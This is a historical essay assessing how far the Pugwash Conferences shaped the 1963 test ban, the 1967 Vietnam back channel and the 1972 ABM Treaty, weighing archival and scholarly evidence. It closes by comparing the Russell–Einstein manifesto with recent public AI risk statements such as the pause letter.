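Pugwash was much more confident about its own effects. In its July 1964 newsletter, it wrote that there was "little doubt" that its discussions had inspired a 1962 Soviet proposal to let each side keep a small nuclear deterrent while it disarmed (Pugwash, 1964). It named two people who had raised such questions at conferences. The physicist Patrick Blackett had done so at Cambridge in 1962, so he could have had some influence, but the British politician Philip Noel-Baker did so only in 1963, after the Soviet foreign minister had made the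 proposal at the United Nations.

### The Soviet report of 1972

The most impressive claim for Pugwash comes from inside the Soviet system. On 24 September 1972 Mikhail Millionshchikov, the head of the Soviet Pugwash group, drafted a report to the leaders of the Academy of Sciences on the movement's first fifteen years. He wrote that governments had taken up several Pugwash proposals and had used them "in working out international agreements and treaties". Evangelista (2023), in *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War*, lists the six agreements that Millionshchikov had in mind:

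- the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, also called the Limited Test Ban Treaty
- the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which was meant to stop more states from getting nuclear weapons
- the Seabed Treaty of 1971, which kept nuclear weapons off the ocean floor
- the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972
- the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which limited defences against nuclear missiles
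- the SALT I agreement of 1972, which froze the number of long-range missile launchers

Evangelista found the document in the Academy's archive. As Evangelista and colleagues note, Millionshchikov was trying to justify continued government support, so he had a reason to claim as much as he could. Half of the agreements he listed were only a few months old. His readers, the Academy's leaders, were close to the state and could have noticed a wild exaggeration. But he could still have overstated Pugwash's influence without saying anything false, because "used in working out" a treaty could mean that negotiators adopted a Pugwash proposal or only that someone in Moscow had a copy of a Pugwash paper.

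Western writers have made similar claims. In *Joseph Rotblat*, his biographer Underwood (2009) credits Pugwash with a part in the test ban, the Biological Weapons Convention and the ABM Treaty, and says Rotblat in particular deserves the credit. Julian Perry Robinson and Martin Kaplan, who was for a time secretary general of Pugwash, also credit it with a role in banning chemical and biological weapons. British Pugwash (2025) writes that the conferences "have been widely credited with laying the foundations" of major treaties. They have been, but Rotblat and his colleagues wrote much of the literature.

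### Telling a bomb from an earthquake

The test ban is the best case for checking these claims, because a particular proposal can be traced from a Pugwash conference into the official talks.

In 1958 Khrushchev stopped Soviet nuclear tests, and Eisenhower stopped American ones five months later. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. Both governments said they wanted a permanent ban, but they disagreed about how to detect cheating. Other countries could detect most tests in the air from far away. But an underground explosion shakes the ground much as an earthquake does, and a distant seismometer may record the tremor without showing which it was. The first movement of the ground is the most useful clue, because an explosion pushes the rock outwards in all directions, while an earthquake pushes it in some directions and pulls it in others. In a weak signal, background noise hides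 this first movement.

The American government therefore wanted to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors. Soviet leaders regarded these visits as a cover for spying. In 1959 scientists from the two countries met to settle the technical questions and largely divided along national lines. American opponents of a ban argued that the Soviet Union could make the signal from a bomb 300 times weaker by setting it off in a huge cavern. *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026) calls that claim exaggerated.

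### The black boxes

In 1962 three American and three Soviet scientists attending Pugwash proposed a way around the problem. Governments would install automatic seismic stations, soon known as black boxes, inside the countries they wanted to monitor. The stations would be unstaffed, so the Soviet Union would not have to accept resident foreign observers. The instruments would be sealed against tampering, and outsiders would collect the recordings. Because the boxes would be near where earthquakes happened, they would pick up clearer signals and leave fewer tremors to investigate.

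Governments took notice quickly. On 22 November 1962 the Labour MP Christopher Mayhew asked the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, about the boxes in the House of Commons. Hansard (1962), the record of Parliament's debates, shows that Macmillan attributed the proposal to the six scientists at Pugwash and promised to consider carefully "any idea that may reduce the gap". But he also warned that the system would need a great many boxes, that people would have to service and replace them, and that the host country might interfere with the instruments, which experts called "spoofing". Another MP asked whether Britain would still want inspections on Soviet soil, and Macmillan said it would.

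By 19 December the Soviet government had offered to accept three boxes on its territory and give international staff access to them. The British minister Joseph Godber replied in a written answer (Hansard, 1962) that such stations could help but could not identify every tremor. Khrushchev also raised the boxes with Kennedy that winter.

The strongest evidence that Pugwash worked as a back channel is that a proposal from scientists of both countries became an official Soviet offer within about four months. It is less clear how this happened inside the Soviet Union. The Soviet scientists may have brought the idea home and persuaded their government. But since they travelled under official instructions, they may also have had permission to float an idea that Moscow already liked. In that case, Pugwash would have given the Soviet government a useful place to try out a concession, but would not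 have changed its mind.

### Three inspections or seven?

The boxes did not settle the dispute. In November, *Faculty Group Speaks On Consequences Of Pugwash Conference* (Bevard, 1962), in the Harvard student newspaper, reported a discussion in which Americans who had been to the conference still saw inspection as the main obstacle to a test ban.

Khrushchev then agreed to a few inspections a year, having spent the previous year refusing to consider any. The two sides argued over the number in the early months of 1963, and the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) followed the dispute in its newsletter. The table uses the figures in FAS's *Progress in Nuclear Test Detection* (1963).

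| Point in dispute | Soviet position | American position |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections a year | 2 or 3 | 18–20 at first, 8–10 in January 1963, then 7 |
| Black boxes on Soviet territory | 3 | At least 7–10 |
| Purpose of the boxes | The main solution to the deadlock | An addition to other detection systems and inspections |

Each side could defend the number of inspections it proposed. Witnesses told Congress in March that about 170 shallow earthquakes above magnitude 4 occurred in the Soviet Union each year. From a distance, seismologists could definitely identify only 20 as earthquakes. Another 75 would show some sign of being earthquakes, and the last 75 would remain unidentified without data from the boxes or other stations. Seven inspections would cover only a fraction of the doubtful cases, but the risk of a visit might still deter a government from cheating. Soviet negotiators could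 reply that if a small sample was enough, three visits might deter as well as seven.

Pugwash explains little of the change in these figures. The United States reduced its demand largely because its own research programme, VELA, had improved detection and found that the Soviet Union had only a third to a half as many relevant earthquakes as experts had thought. The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* also points out that the Soviet offer of three inspections was not new, since Moscow had made the same offer between 1959 and 1961.

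Even seven inspections were too few for some senators, whose votes Kennedy would need to ratify a treaty. Thomas Dodd, who had led the questioning of Pauling in 1960, wrote that the inspection system had become a "hollow shell" after years of concessions. He argued that the Soviet Union could secretly test small weapons underground and develop new ones while the United States made no progress. Adrian Fisher, of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, answered that unlimited testing was the greater danger. Neither the Soviet government nor Congress left Kennedy much room to compromise, and the talks stalled.

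### Why the ban was only partial

The negotiators broke the deadlock by excluding underground tests. The treaty banned tests in the air, in space and under water, which each country could detect from outside the other's territory, so it needed no inspectors or black boxes. France and China did not sign, and the Arms Control Association's *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too* dates their last atmospheric tests to 1974 and 1980.

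In Peace Magazine's *How They Ended an Arms Race* (2025), the physicist Frank von Hippel gives two reasons for the failure to agree on a full ban: Edward Teller and others raised objections about verification, and the Soviet government was not comfortable with seismic monitoring inside the country. Although the Soviets had offered to accept black boxes, this was a limited concession of three boxes in remote earthquake zones. The Americans also wanted some in the heart of western Russia, and a Soviet negotiator in Geneva objected to "complicated" methods of supervising the boxes.

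Historians disagree about the role of scientists. Kai-Henrik Barth, whom Kraft and Sachse quote, thought that Pugwash generated ideas that shaped foreign policy, especially in the test ban and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Underwood calls Pugwash "instrumental" in the 1963 test ban. Paul Rubinson is more sceptical about the whole effort by antinuclear scientists. In *Redefining Science* (2016), he argues that the American government ultimately withstood them and redefined science as strictly technical work that strengthened national security.

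The test-ban talks fit Rubinson's description quite well. By 1963 scientists were helping governments count earthquakes, and after the treaty the United States kept testing underground for almost thirty years. The treaty still had value because it ended most of the fallout that had alarmed people after Castle Bravo, but it did not stop the United States or the Soviet Union from developing new weapons.

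Other influences were at least as strong. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both Kennedy and Khrushchev. From that month until August 1963, Norman Cousins, an American magazine editor and a founder of SANE, unofficially carried messages between them. He had direct access to both men, which no Pugwash conference could offer. Pugwash had helped earlier through Wiesner's talks in Moscow in 1960, and these contacts probably made the negotiations easier. Showing that they made the treaty possible would require evidence that Kennedy and Khrushchev could not have reached the same limited bargain through Cousins and their own diplomats.

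### "Pennsylvania"

A few years later Pugwash provided a literal back channel, but it failed. In June 1967 some participants met in Paris and discussed how to start talks between the United States and North Vietnam. They included Kissinger, then a Harvard professor who advised the State Department, and Herbert Marcovich, a French biologist and leading Pugwash member. Marcovich knew Raymond Aubrac, a hero of the French Resistance. Ho Chi Minh, the North Vietnamese leader, had stayed at Aubrac's house in 1946.

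Marcovich and Aubrac flew to Hanoi in July and met Ho and his prime minister, Pham Van Dong. They learned that North Vietnam would talk if the Americans stopped bombing, and they reported this to Kissinger. The American government code-named the contact Pennsylvania. In August it offered, through the two Frenchmen, to stop the bombing if this led promptly to productive discussions, and said it would assume that North Vietnam would not take advantage of the pause.

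American aircraft had meanwhile made heavy raids around Hanoi. North Vietnam refused the Frenchmen visas for a second visit, so the messages went through Hanoi's representative in Paris, who would not meet Kissinger. Hanoi objected to the conditions and the raids, and the exchange was over by late October. Official talks opened in Paris only in May 1968, after the Tet offensive and President Johnson's decision to cut back the bombing.

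Pugwash calls this episode "the Pugwash back channel during the Vietnam War", and Underwood credits the organisation with helping to establish links between the two countries. Both descriptions are fair, because the meeting produced two messengers whom Ho would receive, and American diplomats could not easily have found such people. But the messengers could not resolve the disagreement over the bombing or stop the air raids that undermined the offer they were carrying.

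### Velikhov, von Hippel and the return of the seismometers

In the 1980s scientists finally put foreign seismic stations on Soviet soil. Accounts of Pugwash sometimes give it some of the credit for this period's successes, but other organisations did most of the work.

After Reagan announced his plan for a space-based missile defence in 1983, the Soviet physicist Yevgeny Velikhov set up a committee of scientists and wrote an open letter to American colleagues. Von Hippel, the chairman of FAS, and Jeremy Stone, its director, answered and went to Moscow that November. Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985 and halted Soviet nuclear tests in August. In October, on a bus in Copenhagen, Velikhov told von Hippel that he wanted a non-governmental group to monitor the main Soviet test site and show that the tests had stopped.

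Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, had been promoting much the same idea. Von Hippel thinks Velikhov may have arrived at it independently or heard Cochran's version from a Soviet colleague. Even the people involved, who remembered the events well, could not say for certain where the idea had come from.

At a workshop in Moscow in May 1986, Cochran proposed seismic stations around the test sites of both countries. Velikhov got his government's approval over a weekend and signed an agreement with the environmental group. American seismologists arrived in Kazakhstan on 9 July with about twenty tons of equipment. In August the House of Representatives voted to stop American tests above one kiloton if the Soviet Union did the same. The Senate took six more years to agree to a halt. Negotiators completed a treaty against all nuclear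 tests in 1996, but it has not come into force.

Pugwash has an indirect claim to some of this. It led to a smaller American–Soviet study group on disarmament. The physicist Richard Garwin, a member of the group, describes a committee that the US National Academy of Sciences set up in 1980 as the group's direct successor. Velikhov and his deputy, Roald Sagdeev, learned a good deal from their discussions with that committee. In Columbia University's *Frank von Hippel Oral History*, von Hippel also points to a different origin. He notes that Velikhov and Sagdeev were both fusion physicists, and that fusion was the most internationally open field of physics. He traces Sagdeev's contacts to the Atoms for Peace conferences, which governments had organised.

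### What Gorbachev's praise can prove

Gorbachev told Rotblat that Pugwash scientists had been crucial in shaping his views against nuclear weapons. He meant mainly his advisers Georgy Arbatov and Velikhov, who had attended Pugwash conferences. A head of government is an unusually good witness to what influenced him, and Gorbachev had no obvious reason to give false credit to an organisation that few people had heard of.

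But he was speaking to the man most closely identified with Pugwash, and his remark does not show how much the conferences influenced his advisers' opinions. Velikhov was a vice-president of the Soviet Academy and had reviewed proposals for missile defence for the leadership. He accompanied Gorbachev to Britain in December 1984 and became a close adviser soon afterwards. He would probably have gained access to Gorbachev without attending Pugwash, and he had learned about arms control from several groups of Americans.

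Gorbachev also had other reasons to want fewer weapons. Evangelista lists the economic cost of the arms race, memories of the Second World War and the rough equality of the two arsenals, which let both sides accept limits without conceding inferiority. Mass protests in the United States added to the pressure for fewer weapons, and about a million people demonstrated in New York in June 1982. Pugwash was one part of a wider movement of scientists and campaigners, and Evangelista counts limits on testing and the Soviet acceptance of intrusive inspections among that movement's successes or partial successes.

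### Rubinson's review and the Nobel Prize

In 2019 the American grant-maker Open Philanthropy published the findings of a literature review on Pugwash that it had funded. The reviewer, Rubinson, had stressed in his book how well the American government resisted antinuclear scientists, but his review was more favourable to Pugwash than the book might suggest. According to Karnofsky's summary in *History of Philanthropy Literature Review* (2019), historians associate Pugwash particularly with the test ban and the ABM Treaty, and people closely involved in negotiating both treaties credited the conferences directly. The review suggests that Pugwash's influence on Soviet policy may have peaked under Gorbachev.

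The two works are compatible, because scientists could influence the terms of a treaty while failing to persuade the American government to give up its weapons. Rubinson's review also collected other people's judgments and testimony, so it has the same weaknesses as its sources. Holden Karnofsky, who ran the grant-maker at the time, thought the review made a "fairly strong case" that Pugwash had influenced politics, but said he had not examined a highly detailed case for its impact. The grant-maker, now called Coefficient Giving, says the meetings "likely contributed significantly" to international cooperation and ultimately to disarmament.

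A donor can reasonably accept weaker evidence than a historian can. The American Pugwash group estimated in 1963 that it needed $50,000 a year, and it usually managed on about half. At that price, even a small chance of having helped with one treaty would make the conferences a good use of money, though this doesn't settle whether they did help.

The 1995 Nobel Peace Prize, which Rotblat and Pugwash shared, is no stronger evidence of their effect. The committee honoured their "efforts to diminish the part played by nuclear arms in international politics", a phrase that does not credit them with any particular treaty. Kraft and Sachse take two unsuccessful nominations in the 1960s as a strong sign that Pugwash had achieved something in its first decade. The nominations show that influential people admired Pugwash, but an organisation can be admired without having much influence. Christiansen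 and Simonen (2025), in *Pugwash in the 21st Century*, write that Pugwash developed a significant reputation despite its "modest impact on world politics".

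## Did Pugwash persuade the Soviet Union to limit missile defence?

The case for Pugwash's influence is stronger for the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 than for any other agreement. At least one leading Soviet scientist very probably changed his mind about missile defence after talking to Americans at and around the conferences, and he and his colleagues had access to Soviet policymakers. It is much less certain that the scientists changed Soviet policy, because Soviet leaders had several other reasons to sign the treaty.

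The American argument for limiting missile defence sounds wrong. Anti-ballistic missiles destroy incoming nuclear missiles, so a government that builds them does not seem to threaten anybody.

### Why a defence can be dangerous

The fullest recent assessment is *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* (Rani, 2022), a case study written for funders of work on reducing the risk of war. It divides the American scientists' case against missile defence into two claims, that defences would speed up the arms race and that they would make a crisis more likely to end in nuclear war.

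The arms-race claim rests on simple arithmetic. Suppose a country keeps 100 missiles to deter attack, and its rival builds a defence that stops half of all incoming missiles. Only 50 would now get through, so the country builds another 100 to restore the original threat. The rival has paid for a defence and is no safer. In general, if a defence stops a fraction *p* of the missiles, a country that wants 100 to get through needs 100/(1 − *p*), which is 400 against a defence that stops three-quarters.

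A rival that builds a defence could even end up worse off. Nobody can test a defence against a full nuclear attack, so cautious planners on the other side will assume that it works well. If they fear that it stops three-quarters of their missiles, they will build 400 so that 100 still get through. If it actually stops only half, 200 would get through, twice as many as before the rival built it.

The claim about crises depends on a different feature of defences. They have a limited number of interceptors, so they cope better with a small attack than a large one. Suppose two countries each have 100 missiles, and 50 interceptors that protect their cities but not their missile sites. Suppose also that a surprise attack would destroy 60 of the victim's missiles on the ground, leaving 40 to fire back.

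| What the enemy fires | Missiles that land if there is no defence | Missiles that land if there are 50 interceptors |
|---|---|---|
| All 100, because nobody has attacked it yet | 100 | 50 |
| The 40 that survived a surprise attack | 40 | 0 |

Without defences, striking first would be suicidal, since 40 thermonuclear weapons would land on the attacker's cities. An attacker with 50 interceptors might escape unharmed, because interceptors that stop only half of a full attack would stop all of the retaliation. The side that strikes first therefore benefits most from a defence. Each government knows that the other can work this out. In a crisis, a government that did not want a war might still attack because it feared that the other was about to.

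In *The emergence of cooperation*, the political scientist Emanuel Adler (1992) cites a historian's observation that most senior American officers thought such theories odd, because the theories seemed to imply that the United States should perhaps not defend its own cities even if it could. Adler traces the ideas to an American epistemic community of scientists, economists and strategists. Many of them knew each other from Cambridge, Massachusetts. Evangelista lists Kissinger, Rostow, Wiesner and the Harvard biochemist Paul Doty among the members of a Harvard–MIT arms control seminar there in about 1960. All four also took part in Pugwash or in the talks that grew out of it.

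### Udaipur, 1964

The twelfth Pugwash conference met in Udaipur, India, from 27 January to 1 February 1964. Two Americans, Jack Ruina and the physicist Murray Gell-Mann, presented a paper, "Ballistic Missile Defense and the Arms Race". Von Hippel (1989) writes in *Arms Control Physics* that, in conversations that year, American scientists argued that missile defences would not work against a determined adversary and would set off a race between offence and defence, and proposed a treaty to limit these defences.

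The Soviet scientists had little reason to agree. Their country was developing its own defence, and that November it paraded a new interceptor, which Western analysts called Galosh. Soviet strategists still planned to strike first if they thought an American attack was coming, so anyone who had learned strategy from them would have found it strange to hear that defences were bad because they encouraged first strikes.

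Millionshchikov, who led the Soviet Pugwash group, was deeply sceptical in January 1964, although accounts of his views differ. Later that year, after further informal meetings with American scientists, he was more sympathetic. Two Americans who had met him before and after these meetings thought they were the reason. Rani considers this strong evidence that the contacts changed a participant's mind. The two Americans had been trying to persuade him, but they dated the change to a few months and knew what he had said at the start, so their testimony is more useful than a general recollection that the talks had gone well.

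There is less evidence about Artsimovich, the fusion physicist to whom Brennan had shown his sketch of a nuclear lock in 1962. Von Hippel names him and Millionshchikov as the two high-level scientists who "helped bring their government around". Von Hippel's source is a 1984 footnote by Raymond Garthoff, an American diplomat who had worked on the treaty negotiations.

Some support comes from an open letter about Reagan's plan, in which Soviet scientists asked American colleagues in 1983 whether they had changed their minds about missile defence. Von Hippel (2013), in *Gorbachev's unofficial arms control advisers*, reports that the letter recalled how American physicists had won senior Soviet physicists over to their view in the late 1960s. The Soviet scientists wanted American allies against Reagan's plan, so they had reason to flatter their readers. They also dated the persuasion a few years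 later than von Hippel's first account did. Still, it is hard to see why they would have invented a story in which Americans taught senior Soviet physicists about strategy.

### The Study Group

A Pugwash conference lasted only a few days and covered many subjects, which left little time to win over a sceptic. At the 1960 Moscow conference, participants proposed a smaller group for Americans and Soviets to discuss arms control in more detail. It became the Soviet-American Disarmament Study group, often called the Doty group after Paul Doty, who led the American side. Adler dates its first meeting to 1965 and says it continued for ten years. If so, it began too late to have changed Millionshchikov's mind in 1964, but it kept the Americans in touch with him and his colleagues until after the treaty.

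Evangelista's evidence suggests that meetings outside the main conferences were crucial. The Americans could return to the argument for limiting missile defence several times, answer objections and put it in terms of Soviet interests. The Soviet scientists also got to know them. Time magazine reported that at the nineteenth Pugwash conference, in the Black Sea resort of Sochi, Millionshchikov hesitantly joined Marshall Shulman, a Columbia University specialist on Russia, in a game of Frisbee and was soon lunging after the disc.

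Soviet scientists could have read the argument against missile defence without Pugwash, since American scientists debated the subject openly and most of those who spoke in public were against it. Some Soviet citizens who never went to Pugwash came to oppose missile defence partly through reading American arguments, but Evangelista thought these people had unusually independent views of Soviet policy. American articles also discussed what was good for the United States, and a Soviet reader could easily suspect that a plea for both sides to stay undefended was a trick. It was harder to suspect this of someone he had known for years. Rani therefore thinks the conferences probably changed views that would otherwise have stayed the same, but calls the evidence for this weak.

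### From the scientists to the Kremlin

A small group decided the Soviet position on missile defence. It included party leader Leonid Brezhnev, premier Alexei Kosygin and the members of an arms control commission. Soviet scientists who attended Pugwash had personal and institutional links to these people, and the leaders greatly respected some of the scientists' superiors. Rotblat called Millionshchikov "a very powerful figure" in *Joseph Rotblat (Pugwash), 1994*, an interview published by Russian Peace and Democracy.

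Soviet leaders also took an interest in what happened at the meetings. At a Pugwash conference in 1967, a leading Soviet scientist argued for limits on missile defence and a Soviet military official argued against them. Rani, citing Evangelista's research, reports that the leadership learned of this open disagreement. That December, Soviet officials attended a meeting of the Study Group. Evangelista adds that a KGB agent who went to Pugwash could have reported directly to the leadership.

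Historians have no record of a scientist urging Brezhnev or Kosygin to limit missile defence. There is very little evidence of direct appeals, and little evidence of any kind about the advice that Soviet leaders received on arms control. According to *Matthew Evangelista, 1994*, Russian Peace and Democracy's notes of a conversation that March, Evangelista had found less in the Soviet archives than he might have hoped. Soviet government secrecy is enough to explain the gap, so the lack of documents does not show that the scientists kept quiet. But the whole case for Pugwash's influence depends on the scientists' arguments having reached Soviet leaders, and historians have had to infer that they did.

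### Kosygin at Glassboro

Kosygin, the Soviet premier, was still not persuaded to limit missile defences in June 1967, whatever Soviet leaders had heard from their scientists. He met President Johnson that month in Glassboro, New Jersey. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2020), this was the first time the United States had put the case for limiting missile defences to Soviet leaders. Over lunch, Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, explained to Kosygin why such defences were destabilising. The National Security Archive (2021) describes him as "bemused" by the explanation. Time's *Foreign Relations* reported that McNamara argued for a mutual freeze on production, and that Gromyko gave the standard Soviet answer that the country needed defences against American missiles.

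Kosygin told Johnson that he was still shocked by a speech in which McNamara had called offensive weapons cheaper than defensive ones. According to the American record, Read's *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State*, he complained that this was a commercial approach to the problem. The arms-race argument depends on this comparison of costs, because a country will only respond to a defence by building more missiles if it can afford them. Kosygin's shock suggests that nobody had yet explained the argument to him in a way he could accept, three years after Millionshchikov had been persuaded by it.

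His other objection, which had little to do with the theory, was that the American proposals seemed to cover only defensive systems. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* records him saying that he could not agree to that. The United States then had many more long-range missiles than the Soviet Union, so limiting defences alone would have preserved its lead. Johnson replied that he wanted to discuss offensive weapons too.

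Later in 1967 McNamara announced that the United States would build a missile defence after all. The system, called Sentinel, was to be light, with fifteen sites in the continental United States and one each in Alaska and Hawaii. Soviet leaders could reasonably have doubted his earlier warnings about the dangers of such defences. This partly supports Evangelista's view that scientists mattered, because Soviet scientists had known their American colleagues for years and could vouch for their sincerity, while nobody in Moscow could vouch for McNamara's.

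According to the State Department, Soviet leaders delayed the talks by demanding settlements in Vietnam and the Middle East first. Warsaw Pact troops invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968, on the eve of an announcement that talks would begin. The two governments finally opened the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) in November 1969.

### What the treaty limited

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the ABM Treaty in May 1972. It barred each country from deploying a missile defence of its whole territory but allowed two local systems, one around its capital and one around an intercontinental missile launch site. In 1974 they cut this to one system each, around either the capital or a launch site. The treaty lasted until 2002, when the United States withdrew so that it could develop missile defences freely.

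Rani doubts that the limits did much directly to slow the arms race. The Soviet stockpile of warheads kept growing quickly after 1972, and it probably would not have grown much faster without the treaty. Neither country had near-term plans for a defence that could stop a full attack. Some strategists also rejected the arms-race argument. An older essay reprinted in *From the Archive* (2021) calls the action-and-reaction theory that opponents of missile defence used in 1968–70 simple and incorrect, and says they knew little about how the United States came to build its weapons.

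The treaty's clearest benefit was political. It was part of the first agreement on strategic weapons between the two countries, it made later talks easier, and both governments publicly accepted that defences could be destabilising. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), a historical essay on why countries limit weapons, treats the treaty as an example of an agreement that succeeded because it served several purposes at once. Supporters could value it as a step towards disarmament, a source of stability or a way to gain an advantage, which makes it harder to say which argument persuaded whom.

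### Evangelista's case

The main argument for Pugwash's influence is in Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999), which he wrote from the Soviet archives. He argues, roughly, that Soviet scientists learned the stability argument from Americans and used their access to Soviet leaders to press it at important moments. During the same years, by his account, the leaders came to understand the argument, and Soviet officials began to use it in public and in private talks with the Americans. He reasons that no other consideration was strong enough by itself to make the leaders give up defences, so the scientists probably tipped the balance. Many observers consider the influence of such groups negligible, as the book's publisher acknowledges in its description.

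*Unarmed Forces* makes its case carefully, and Abrams (2001), in a review, praised it for comparing the groups' influence with other explanations at each stage. But the timing is only suggestive, because American officials were making the same argument to Soviet leaders from 1967. The change in language is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a government that wants an agreement has good reason to use the other side's terms whether or not it shares their views. Cameron (2025), in *Negotiating Primacy*, describes something similar in the arms talks of the 1980s, when both superpowers justified their aims by appealing to strategic stability but disagreed about what it required.

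Adler also thinks that an American idea spread to the Soviet Union and ended up in the treaty, and he cites the Udaipur paper and the Doty group. But he gives the American government a larger role. In his account, a group of American experts worked out the theory, the government adopted it as the basis for negotiation, and the negotiations then helped to spread it. On this view, Pugwash would be one of several ways Soviet leaders learned of the idea, and the official talks were a more direct one.

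### Other reasons to sign

Soviet leaders may simply have concluded that missile defence did not work. Velikhov (1989), in *Science and Scientists for a Nuclear-Weapon-Free World*, describes arguments among Soviet scientists that owed little to American strategic theory. In the late 1960s some of them wanted to destroy warheads with lasers or particle beams. Artsimovich led the opposition, arguing that the warheads were small, built to survive great heat and hard to keep a beam on, and that the atmosphere would interfere with the beam. In 1969 the physicist Gersh Budker proposed putting beam weapons in space, and Artsimovich and a colleague defeated the idea in the Academy of Sciences. Yuli Khariton, a senior figure in the nuclear weapons programme, then pressed for a frank critique of the beam weapons work. The scientists gave it to the government, which stopped the programme at about the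 time of the treaty.

If Soviet leaders agreed to limit missile defence because they thought it would not work, Soviet scientists had a great deal of influence and Pugwash had little. Artsimovich knew the stability argument from his American friends, but he did not need it to explain to Brezhnev's officials why a laser would miss. The two arguments even conflict, because a defence that everyone knows to be useless cannot tempt anybody to strike first.

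The same history also suggests that the Soviet government had not entirely given up on missile defence. The beam programme was still running until about 1972, and the treaty left room to test ground-based defences that used "other physical principles". Velikhov calls this provision a reminder of the interest in beam weapons at the time. The Russian International Affairs Council's *Disarmament in History and at Present* reports that the Soviet side insisted on it because it still hoped for a laser defence.

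Brezhnev and Kosygin also badly wanted some arms control agreement with the United States, as Evangelista accepts. Rani thinks this would not have been enough to make them limit missile defences if they had been optimistic about them, because they would have been giving up something valuable. But if they expected little from defences, they could get an agreement without giving up much.

In a note, Adler lists further Soviet motives for limiting missile defence. Soviet leaders thought that the Americans were well ahead in technology. They knew that missiles carrying several warheads each were coming, which would make any defence easier to overwhelm. They also wanted better relations with the West, money for the civilian economy, and recognition from the United States as an equal. By 1972 the Soviet Union had also built many more missiles, and the SALT I agreement froze launchers on both sides,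 so Kosygin's objection to a deal on defences alone no longer applied, even if nobody had persuaded him that it was mistaken.

### An even chance

Rani considers two accounts about equally likely. In one, every technical adviser was pessimistic about missile defence, and the leaders would have accepted limits whatever they thought about stability. In the other, which is Evangelista's, enough optimism remained that the scientists' warnings were crucial. The case study tests six claims that supporters make for Track II diplomacy, and its verdicts reflect this uncertainty.

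| Claim about Track II talks | Evidence from Pugwash and the ABM Treaty |
|---|---|
| Participants come up with new policy ideas | None |
| Participants change their minds | Strong |
| They would not have changed their minds otherwise | Weak |
| They change their governments' policy | Weak |
| The talks share information and build relationships | None for information that helped the governments, strong for relationships |
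| The resulting policy is better for both sides | Weak |

The American scientists came to Pugwash with a finished argument about missile defence, rather than working one out with their Soviet colleagues. The governments also do not seem to have used the conferences to exchange information about their own plans.

One reader who commented on the study when it appeared pointed out that its conclusion, that Track II talks "can have very large effects", was stronger than its reasoning supported. If it was equally likely that Soviet leaders would have agreed anyway, and they were already strongly inclined to, Pugwash may have raised the chance of a treaty without being decisive. The reader asked for explicit probabilities. Replying to another comment, Rani made a more precise claim, that if Pugwash had any effect, it was to make Soviet negotiators propose extensive limits and want an agreement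 on them. That is a reasonable position, but it leaves open whether Pugwash had any effect.

A doctoral student writing about arms control agreements raised the other objection. Rani had chosen Pugwash because it was among the most successful examples of Track II diplomacy, and a case chosen for its success cannot show how often such talks succeed. Rani answered that the study was meant only to find out how much such talks can achieve at best. A donor may care mostly about this if a few great successes account for nearly all the good such talks do. But someone deciding whether to start a new series of talks also needs to know how many others achieved nothing, which the study does not show.

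### Three conditions

Rani concludes from the case that success requires participants who have access to decision-makers and meet often enough to trust each other, and at least one government already inclined towards the policy.

Evangelista argues that respect for scientists gave them privileged access to the Soviet leadership, while American scientists had to compete with many other groups for their government's attention. That access was unusually valuable because a few Soviet leaders, once convinced, could act without worrying about a hostile legislature. *The paradox of state strength* (Evangelista, 1995) shows that this changed after 1989, when people who worked with foreigners on disarmament could promote their ideas much more freely in Moscow but were less able to get them adopted. Talks modelled on Pugwash may therefore achieve less in a country where scientists can speak freely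 but few of them know anyone in power.

Trust took years to develop. By the time missile defence came up, the party had loosened its control over the Soviet delegates, and some of the participants knew each other well. Rani suspects that talks are much less promising when people meet rarely or when a government uses its delegates to push its existing policy.

The third condition limits what the other two can achieve. Marcovich and Aubrac could reach Ho Chi Minh in 1967, but neither government would accept the other's terms. On missile defence, the scientists were arguing for limits to people who were already partly receptive. They probably did not know this in 1964, when both countries were developing defences and the Soviet leadership showed no interest in limits.

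Scientists may also tend to choose subjects on which governments are close to agreeing. Chen (2019) studied the network of Pugwash participants alongside cooperation between their countries and found that each reinforced the other. In this account, experts anticipate where states might cooperate and supply information that helps them do it. Chen quotes Artsimovich, who told a Pugwash audience in 1963 that diplomacy was an antiquated vehicle and that their job was to clear obstacles from its path. If Artsimovich was right, a treaty that follows a scientific discussion is weak evidence that the discussion caused it, since the scientists may have picked the topic because a treaty was already possible.

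## Which features of the manifesto did AI risk statements copy?

People who warn about advanced AI have mostly done what Russell did in 1955, publishing a text signed by eminent people, rather than working in private as Pugwash mostly did. Between March 2023 and July 2026, organisers published six prominent AI risk statements, meaning public texts in which many people warn of severe harm from advanced AI. Only the organisers of the Rome Declaration, which Nobel laureates and others signed in July 2026, openly copied the manifesto. The other five resemble it in several ways, but the people behind them named different precedents or none.

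### Six statements in three years

The first was the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March and usually known as the pause letter. The institute (FLI) is a think tank that campaigns on large-scale risks. The signatories asked all AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not stop. Companies and outside experts were to use the time to write shared safety rules.

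Two months later, the Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence calling for "the risk of extinction from AI" to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The centre, a non-profit in San Francisco, explained that people found it hard to voice concerns about the most severe risks. It wanted to "open up discussion" and to create common knowledge, so that each worried expert would know how many others were worried too. This comes close to saying that the statement was meant to make the concern respectable, an aim that Russell's text never states so plainly.

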